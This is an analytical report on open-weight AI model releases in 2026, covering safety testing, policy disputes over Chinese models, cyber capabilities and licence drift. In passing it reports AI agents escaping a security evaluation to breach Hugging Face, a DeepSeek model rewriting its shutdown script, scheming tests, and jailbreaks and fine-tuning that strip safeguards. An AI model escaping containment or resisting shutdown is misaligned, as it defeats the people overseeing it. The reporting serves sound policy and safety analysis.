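gpt-oss gave application developers weaker tools for preventing misuse than OpenAI's hosted models did. Developers can put their rules in a system prompt, which should take priority over what the user types. In one test, the larger gpt-oss kept its system prompt secret 83 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. OpenAI conceded that developers might be less able to prevent misuse through system prompts. The result weakens Mistral's argument that safeguards belong in the application, at least for applications that rely on instructions alone. Developers can also fine-tune gpt-oss to resist attacks they encounter, or filter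 its answers with separate software.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026, under Apache 2.0. It has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. Two weeks later, the company explained its approach to safety in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

It argued that open weights "put AI development in many hands", and that people should be able to shape their models directly because they know best what AI should do in their own work. It also warned that concentrating expertise in a few laboratories would leave everyone else less able to "understand, adapt, or govern the technology". Open weights help outsiders understand and adapt a model, and they help less directly with governance by letting researchers examine a system that lawmakers might want to regulate.

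Hardware limits how many people can run Inkling themselves. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors. People without such a machine can use it through hosting companies or through Tinker, Thinking Machines' paid service for fine-tuning models. Customers own the models they make with Tinker and carry the safety risk, as The Next Web (2026) noted.

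Thinking Machines' staff tested what Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, knew about weapons and hacking, and whether the models could use that knowledge. They also tried ordinary harmful requests, and pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Four outside organisations then got early access to Inkling to test it. Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become, much as OpenAI had done.

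| Outside tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and breaches of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognises that it is being tested |

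The tests covered a broader range of subjects than OpenAI's. A model can harm a distressed user without giving anyone a new capability, and a study limited to weapons and hacking would not detect that harm.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It called staying behind the most dangerous open models "important but not sufficient", and said it had also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

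Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports results from a safety test called FORTRESS. On the adversarial part, Inkling scored 78.0 per cent, about the same as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and far above DeepSeek V4 Pro's 36.0, but below the 96.0 of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. On the part made up of harmless requests, Inkling scored 95.9 per cent and Claude Fable 5 only 55.1, so the closed model's extra caution made it much worse at handling harmless requests. Thinking Machines published both scores, which let users see this trade-off; OpenAI's card had left it out.

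According to the card, Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play, and developers should add their own filters. The card includes no scores for the versions with refusals suppressed, which matter most for an open release. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. OpenAI had published a detailed paper on its worst-case tests, so outsiders could examine its reasoning more closely.

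### A staged path that Inkling did not take

In the same essay, Thinking Machines proposed releasing more dangerous models in stages. The basic rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports, learn from it, and then decide whether to go further.

A small group of defenders would first use the model on Thinking Machines' servers to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The company cited Anthropic's decision to give selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the hosted model to improve protection, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone decided whether to publish the weights. The company presented these steps as options rather than a fixed sequence.

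Hosted fine-tuning is the newest part of this plan. A customer supplies training data and gets a customised model, while the provider keeps the weights, watches for abuse and can cut the customer off. Thinking Machines said this captured most of the benefits of openness. The claim is reasonable for a company that wants a specialised model, but someone who wants independence from the provider gets much less. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it would also profit if this stage lasted a long time.

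| | GPT-2 (2019) | Thinking Machines' proposal (2026) | Inkling (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each step widened | The size of the published model | Access to the same model | Everything on the same day |
| Whether the developer could undo a step | No | Yes, until it published the weights | No |
| Who had access before the public | Four research institutions | Defenders and researchers | Four testing organisations |
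| Time between first and last step | Nine months | Unspecified, but short enough to keep up with AI | None |

The proposal improves on GPT-2's staged release because people would test the actual model while the company could still withdraw it. OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 first and had to guess from people's experience with them how the largest would behave. If people discovered a serious problem, OpenAI could hold back the next version but could not recall those it had already published. Monitored users may behave better than people with a private copy, though, so even a trial without incidents would leave some doubt.

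Inkling itself did not go through these stages. On the release date, Thinking Machines listed the weights for download alongside access through Tinker and other companies. Testers had early access, but there was no period when the public could use the model only under supervision.

The company treated Inkling-Small a little more cautiously. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that it previewed the model on 15 July and held back the weights until it had finished testing. It released the weights on 30 July with the same conclusion about risk, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Willison quoted the company as promising the weights "once that work is complete", which sounds as if it had already decided to release them.

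Thinking Machines could defend this under its own rule, because the plan is meant for stronger models and one that adds no material risk may not need a slow release. But the company had not decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, what should cause a pause, or how to measure whether society was ready. It promised a more detailed framework with "stop conditions". Until it publishes that framework, nobody can tell whether it would hold back a model that customers were waiting for.

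### How small steps add up

Both companies based their conclusions partly on comparing their model with others that people could already download. Like any estimate of marginal risk, this comparison can miss danger that builds up over successive releases.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a score measures how much a model helps someone carry out an attack, and a model that scores 80 could let a novice succeed where he would otherwise have failed. The best open model scores 50. Suppose also that every developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than 5 per cent above the best open one.

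| Release | Score | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.0 | | |
| 1st | 52.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 63.8 | 5% | 28% |
| 9th | 77.6 | 5% | 55% |
| 10th | 81.4 | 5% | 63% |

The tenth release passes the danger point, yet its developer can truthfully report that it added only 5 per cent. If some company releases such a model every month, this takes ten months. Measurement uncertainty makes the problem worse. The first step is only 2.5 points, and Wallace and colleagues reported uncertainty of several percentage points in some of their tests, so a developer could honestly find no difference after a step of that size.

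The comparison for gpt-oss changed when two new Chinese models appeared during testing. Developers can also use open models to help train new ones. According to Axios, Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. Developers can now compare other models with Inkling as well.

One reply is that a single developer can do little about this. If the company behind the tenth model keeps it private, another company may publish something similar the following month, and the public will have given up a useful model in exchange for a brief delay. That may be true, but all ten developers could say the same, which is a reason for them to agree on a limit rather than have none.

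A better reply is to add a fixed limit to the comparison. Wallace and colleagues recommended this themselves, warning that a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements". In the example, a limit of 80 would block the tenth model however little it adds. METR's objection matters because OpenAI meant its High level to work as such a limit. If the company keeps the limit secret, outsiders cannot see how close a model came to it or whether the company has moved it.

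gpt-oss may have come fairly close. METR noted that o3, which OpenAI used as its comparison, was near the High level and had beaten the expert standard in three of four biology tests. Being slightly weaker than o3 is therefore only moderately reassuring, especially since OpenAI could monitor people who used o3 and could not do so for gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines adds that society's defences can improve, so a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable later. Suppose that better security raises the danger point by two points with each release. The tenth model, at 81.4, is then well below the danger point of 100. But the scores grow by a larger amount each time, and the seventeenth model reaches 114.6, when the danger point is 114. Better defences delay the first dangerous model by seven releases. As the company acknowledged, its approach works only if defences improve as fast as the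 models do.

### Safeguards that survive modification

These limits would matter less if developers could publish weights that nobody could make dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

OpenAI's own attack on gpt-oss confirmed that ordinary safety tuning does not provide this protection. Some researchers have tried simulating hostile fine-tuning while they train a model, so that it keeps its safeguards afterwards. Others have tried "unlearning", which attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that further training on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning. Stephen Casper, who researches such safeguards, similarly said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current defences fail after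 only dozens of steps of hostile training.

Filtering the training text has done better. Safety tuning teaches a model not to reveal dangerous material, whereas filtering tries to keep it from learning that material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which the University of Oxford equated to up to 25,000 scientific papers. They resisted for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

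Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone gave them. A person can paste a relevant paper into the prompt or let the model search the web. The attacker still has to know what to look for, so filtering removes some of the help a novice would get. It works best alongside other safeguards.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had seen the full biology datasets. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it did not. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, since halving a dataset leaves a lot of biology in place and gpt-oss is a much larger model. A capable model might also work out some of what it never read, as Thinking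 Machines warned. On the positive side, Wallace and colleagues thought an attacker might gain little by adding the missing text back.

Bengio and colleagues called safeguards for open models "immature", and researchers had not solved the problem by mid-2026. Filtering training data was still the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model, but Thinking Machines described the larger aim of separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence as an open research question. Its model card for Inkling mentions filtering "to advance safety or other objectives" without listing the subjects removed.

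Cybersecurity will be harder to filter than biology. Few customers need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can leave out that material without making the model much less useful. But finding and repairing a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it, and programming is one of the main things people want these models to do.

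## The dispute over open weights in 2026

After DeepSeek published R1, American supporters of open models argued that the United States should compete with China by publishing more models of its own. In July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, led some US officials to consider restricting Chinese open models instead. Much of the American AI industry objected, including companies that keep their best models closed.

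### Kimi K3 and talk of a ban

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up backed by Alibaba, announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026), the model beat the best OpenAI and Anthropic models in some applications. Moonshot called it "the next generation of open frontier models" on its release page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026).

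Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several restrictions in 2025, including putting Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American users without a licence. Another option was an executive order requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared the restrictions would hold back innovation stopped them, but some of those colleagues had since left the government. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials could discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban, through purchasing rules, threats to put companies on the Entity List and public pressure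 on American customers.

The same week, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which recounts a New York Times investigation, adds that officials discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers.

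Restrictions would have affected many American businesses. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of US start-ups build on Chinese models. He was especially worried that defence contractors write software with Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. Ramaswamy and Perault had applied the same percentage only to developers who build with open source tools, a much narrower group, so Cotton's figure may be too high.

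David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the leading closed laboratories, which he said "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about powerful open models. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). OpenAI regarded open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that it had not yet described.

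### From 25 signatories to more than 270

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July by 25 companies and groups, urged the government not to restrict open weights. Its signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier.

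OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were initially missing from the letter on open weights, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. The letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied on 27 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

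Many signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face depend on people using open models. DoorDash, the food delivery company, signed while two congressional committees were investigating its use of Chinese models. These commercial interests make the number of signatures weaker evidence that the public would benefit, though they do not make the argument wrong.

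OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether such support was genuine. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Three weeks after signing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The letter's wording allowed both positions, because it opposed "premature restrictions" without explaining when a restriction would stop being premature. The 2023 joint statement on openness had similarly left "open" undefined.

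### Access, competition and control

The signatories argued first that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". However, K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so most people will use it through a hosting company.

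Their second claim was that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". K3 offers some support for this, since seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, soon after Moonshot published the weights. But most charged the same price as Moonshot, and the licence limits this competition. A business that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot's previous licence had only required large companies to display the model's name. Willison credited Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

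Even without such terms, competition mostly moves gains between AI companies and their customers. Giving a hospital or factory more suppliers to choose from does not by itself give people who lose work to AI a share of the profits.

The third claim was that organisations with their own copy of a model can protect their data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one provider. Anthropic's suspension of two models under a US export-control directive that June had shown why a customer might want to avoid such dependence. But running the model gives control to the organisation, not to the employees or job applicants it uses the model to assess.

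The letter never mentions China, although Chinese models had prompted it. A reader could accept everything it says about American open models and still support a ban on Chinese ones. But Axios reported that powerful American alternatives were limited and that Chinese models were cheaper and more practical, so a ban would have removed much of the access that the signatories wanted to protect.

### Security after release

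The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to track down or undo. They admitted these risks more clearly than Zuckerberg had in his 2024 essay.

They replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying only on closed models creates "single points of failure". The July break-in at Hugging Face, one of the signatories, illustrates both points. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, agents from OpenAI, a developer best known for its closed models, escaped from a security evaluation and breached Hugging Face's infrastructure. When Anthropic's models then refused much of the response work, Hugging Face's staff turned to an open Chinese model, as Nolan had reported.

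The episode is good evidence that legitimate defenders sometimes need a model that refuses less, but weaker evidence that everyone does. A developer can give verified defenders special access to a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and as Thinking Machines later proposed for its own strongest models. But this only helps organisations the developer has already approved, and a company under attack may not have time to apply. An open model that its staff have already downloaded avoids that delay.

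The letter is less convincing on what to do before release. It calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for evidence of harm can be reasonable with a hosted model, but thousands of people may already have copies of an open model by the time that evidence appears. The signatories concede that release is irreversible, which is a reason to test a model before publishing it, but the letter never proposes requiring such tests.

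### Distillation

The letter also defends distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models. It asks policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques with misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful extraction from closed models through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter.

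A broad ban on distillation would also prohibit ordinary model development. Meta had used distillation to make Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark, and Thinking Machines had trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models. Moonshot, by contrast, was accused of using another company's closed model without permission. The letter does not define unlawful extraction, so both OpenAI, which had warned about distillation, and companies that wanted as few limits as possible could sign it.

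### Who would govern

The signatories never used the word "democratize", but most of their case concerns three of its meanings. They wanted more organisations to use and develop AI, and they expected competition to spread the profits. They did not address another meaning, the democratization of governance. They asked policymakers to provide computing power, datasets and evaluation tools, and otherwise to avoid restrictions, which would leave companies to decide which of their models to publish.

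Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. Both sides' proposals fit that description. The signatories wanted to spread power over AI from a few companies to many, while opponents of Chinese open models would have kept more of it with a few American companies. Under either proposal, the public would have had little influence on what the companies built.

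### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a company post on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. He thought open weights were irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He thought open-weight models could be riskier in this respect, because developers can hardly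 monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing such crimes.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and prevent smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
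- Developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years at best. He wanted testing to settle such questions and mentioned research that might make open models safer.

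This addresses the letter's weakest point because the tests would come before the release. Unlike the letter, it also gives governments some say over which models are too dangerous to publish. But Amodei did not explain what should happen when an open model fails the tests. If testers must assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, a strict test could keep the most capable open models off the market while letting through a closed model with the same abilities. That may be the right result if the closed developer's monitoring works, though it would also benefit Anthropic.

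His other two measures would slow the Chinese companies that were publishing the strongest open models, so he could oppose a ban and still expect fewer of these models to appear. This may partly explain why his denial conflicts with The New York Times' account of Anthropic's lobbying. Axios quoted a source who said that leading laboratories "or their allies" brought the government an idea for banning open models every three to five months, but did not name them.

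Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also suggested that every model, including Chinese open ones, should have to pass safety tests to enter the American market. By Amodei's own reasoning, this would do little about criminals, who do not need market access. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thought this possible because biological attacks threaten China too.

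Neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories discussed what open weights offer people living under authoritarian governments. A government can block a foreign chatbot or demand a domestic provider's records, and a foreign company can withdraw from the country. A dissident who has already downloaded a small model can use it offline to translate, summarise documents or write software, without anyone else seeing the questions. This case for democratizing use relies heavily on independence from the provider, and it is much stronger for publishing small models that run on a laptop than for publishing K3, which a private person cannot run. A downloaded model may also carry a government's censorship, as R1 did, until someone retrains it.

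### How far open models trail

The case for giving defenders a head start depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks, then looked for an earlier closed model with similar results. The leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

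CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reached similar figures for GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai had released in June.

| Open model | Tester | What it tested | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
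| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

AISI considered the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly.

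Price matters as well as ability. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on these attacks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude, and so may not need the better model.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. At first it seemed they might not. When the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, it failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks in a test called ExploitBench. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concluded that people might be more alarmed than the threat warranted.

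### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company planned to finish its safety tests, strengthen the safeguards and limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, according to Baptista and Chen. An observer they quoted knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. Z.ai gave selected partners access first, and its language resembled Anthropic's for Project Glasswing, which gave chosen defenders access to Mythos Preview.

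Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline. noze's *GLM-5.3* described the licence as close to MIT except for one clause that applies above $10 billion. The delay resembled a staged release, but Z.ai had announced the date before completing the tests, as Mistral later did with Large 4. Limits on sensitive functions also cannot bind anyone who runs the full weights privately.

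Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, an ability the researchers had first seen in Mythos Preview five months earlier. On ExploitBench, used here to test attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks involving other open source software, GLM-5.3 had a success rate of 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

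*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) also recounts how one researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work had evidently not produced strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what attackers could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

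Anthropic was testing a competitor's product and had a commercial reason to stress its faults. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model on 17 September, so Anthropic is not the only source for the central finding. Success rates were low, with GLM-5.3 failing in almost nine out of ten attempts on the first test, although an attacker with a private copy can keep trying without anyone noticing.

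The result narrows the argument from marginal risk. In July, one could argue that the best open models lacked the most dangerous hacking skills of closed ones. By September, one of them had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Defenders used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but it lasted less than half a year.

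Vonk regularly recommends running models at home because nobody can take them away, change them or raise their price. He recognised that GLM-5.3 was dangerous for the same reason. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The firm wanted rules based on a model's abilities and risks, whether or not its weights were open, a position close to Amodei's.

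### The position in December 2026

The US government did not ban Chinese open models. The Decoder reported that officials shelved the idea after the industry protested and turned to making American models more competitive. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list under its Chinese name, Zhipu, but Americans still downloaded its GLM-5.3 model. Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder by changing its own service.

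On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in American business. The committees compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to replace at public expense. They recommended building an American alternative, tracking where companies use Chinese models and penalising illicit distillation. They also argued that China had begun to make money from the dependence it had created, citing new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. But Meta and Mistral have used similar terms, so the licences are poor evidence of a government strategy.

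The committees' clearest example of harm came from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The committees cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers its models through a hosted service, so the attacker may not have needed the published weights.

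In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought Beijing had yet to decide how to balance the two. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights. Either government could therefore reduce the supply of Chinese models to the rest of the world.

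On 3 December DeepSeek, which had released R1 under the MIT licence, published a policy on releasing its models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will keep publishing weights, but a model approved for its hosted service will need separate approval for download. DeepSeek will compare each model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

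| Level | Ability in any one area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | An analysis of critical dangers, measures to reduce risk, tests without external safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
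| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a safety margin below critical thresholds |

DeepSeek will test the model without its hosted service's filters before publishing any weights. In a test by Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them.

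The policy partly addresses the danger that builds up when each release is only slightly stronger than the last. Any model that matches the best open one must undergo an analysis of critical dangers, however small the improvement. But the boundary between L2 and L3 rises whenever closed models improve, so a model that would need a proven safety margin this year might not need one next year. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and its own committee makes the decision. The company promised to explain in each model card which risks it had evaluated and why it published the model, but it did not commit to publishing the full safety analysis for its most capable models, so outsiders have much the same problem METR had with OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds for gpt-oss.

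## What happens to licences and model cards as models are copied

DeepSeek's release policy, like most of the decisions described so far, covers the first publication of a model. Other people then copy and alter the model, and their versions may not keep the original terms and warnings. Much of this happens on Hugging Face, which pursues its stated mission of democratizing machine learning by letting anyone download a model, change it and publish the result. The site also records each model's licence and, if the uploader declares it, the model it came from, so researchers can measure what is lost in copying.

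### How a use restriction should travel

A permissive licence mainly requires anyone who publishes a derivative to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. A use-restricted licence requires more. RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that people may put a model or its derivatives under a new licence, as long as the same use restrictions apply to the derivatives and to anything made from them. The idea comes from copyleft, a kind of software licence that requires modified versions to keep the original terms. According to a description published by the OECD, the aim is to dissuade people from misusing the derivatives. Without such a rule, someone could escape the restrictions by fine-tuning the model once.

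Google's licence for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, forbids using the models to produce sexually explicit content, among other things. It also requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. A hobbyist might fine-tune Gemma to write fiction, and a small company might then build a story-writing app on the result.

| Step | What should happen | How the restriction can vanish |
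|---|---|---|
| Google publishes Gemma | Everyone who downloads it receives the terms | Someone uploads a copy elsewhere without them |
| The hobbyist publishes the fine-tuned model | Its page names the Gemma licence and includes the terms | The hobbyist enters "MIT" as the licence |
| The company releases the app | The company obeys the ban and passes the terms on | The company reads only the "MIT" label, or never mentions the model's terms |

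Google's terms still apply after the hobbyist enters "MIT", because the hobbyist cannot grant permission that Google withheld. But the company sees a familiar label and has little reason to look further.

Meta required people to accept its licence and share their contact details before downloading Llama 3, but unofficial copies let them get the model without doing either. Choksi and colleagues found long discussions on the model's page among people whom Meta had refused, and several commenters pointed them to copies that others had uploaded. On the page for OrangeMix, an anime image generator based on Stable Diffusion, a user asked whether commercial use was allowed, having found different answers on different websites.

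### Licences down the family tree

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models. The licence differed in about 48,000 pairs, or 15 per cent.

When the label changed, it usually changed in a consistent direction. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84 per cent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Gemma's licence came first, followed by two of the Llama licences. Seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive, and most of the last eight were permissive or copyleft. Gemma's licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

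The order runs only roughly from strict to loose. MIT comes before BLOOM's use-restricted licence, and a general OpenRAIL label comes after Apache 2.0, which suggests that some developers added restrictions. Some changes are also consistent with the original terms. Someone who modifies an MIT-licensed model may put stricter terms on their version if they keep the original notice, whereas an MIT label on a Gemma derivative is much harder to defend. The data are a snapshot, so "drift" here means a change from parent to derivative rather than over the years.

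### From models to applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that load popular Hugging Face models and found 136,375 projects. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the projects that used it.

In 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links between models and the projects that used them, the project broke the model's terms by the team's rules, almost always because the project had a permissive licence and the model did not. Most of these conflicts involved models under machine-learning licences, which are written specifically for AI. Projects that used such models kept the licence in only 0.4 per cent of cases.

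This is good evidence that applications rarely repeat a model's terms, but weaker evidence that their developers violate them. The result depends heavily on the rules for counting a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. When they applied European Union rules designed for ordinary software, the rate of conflicts fell from 35.5 to 3.2 per cent. Those rules do not cover use restrictions, so they probably miss real conflicts. But many programs download a model from Hugging Face instead of including it, and a programmer who puts that code under MIT may not be claiming anything about the model's weights.

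The audit also did not examine how people used the applications. Whether a story-writing app includes Gemma's terms does not show whether people use it to produce content those terms forbid.

### Missing licence texts

Some of the same researchers then checked whether models, datasets and applications labelled with permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) met even the modest conditions of those licences (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*).

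| | Number examined | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
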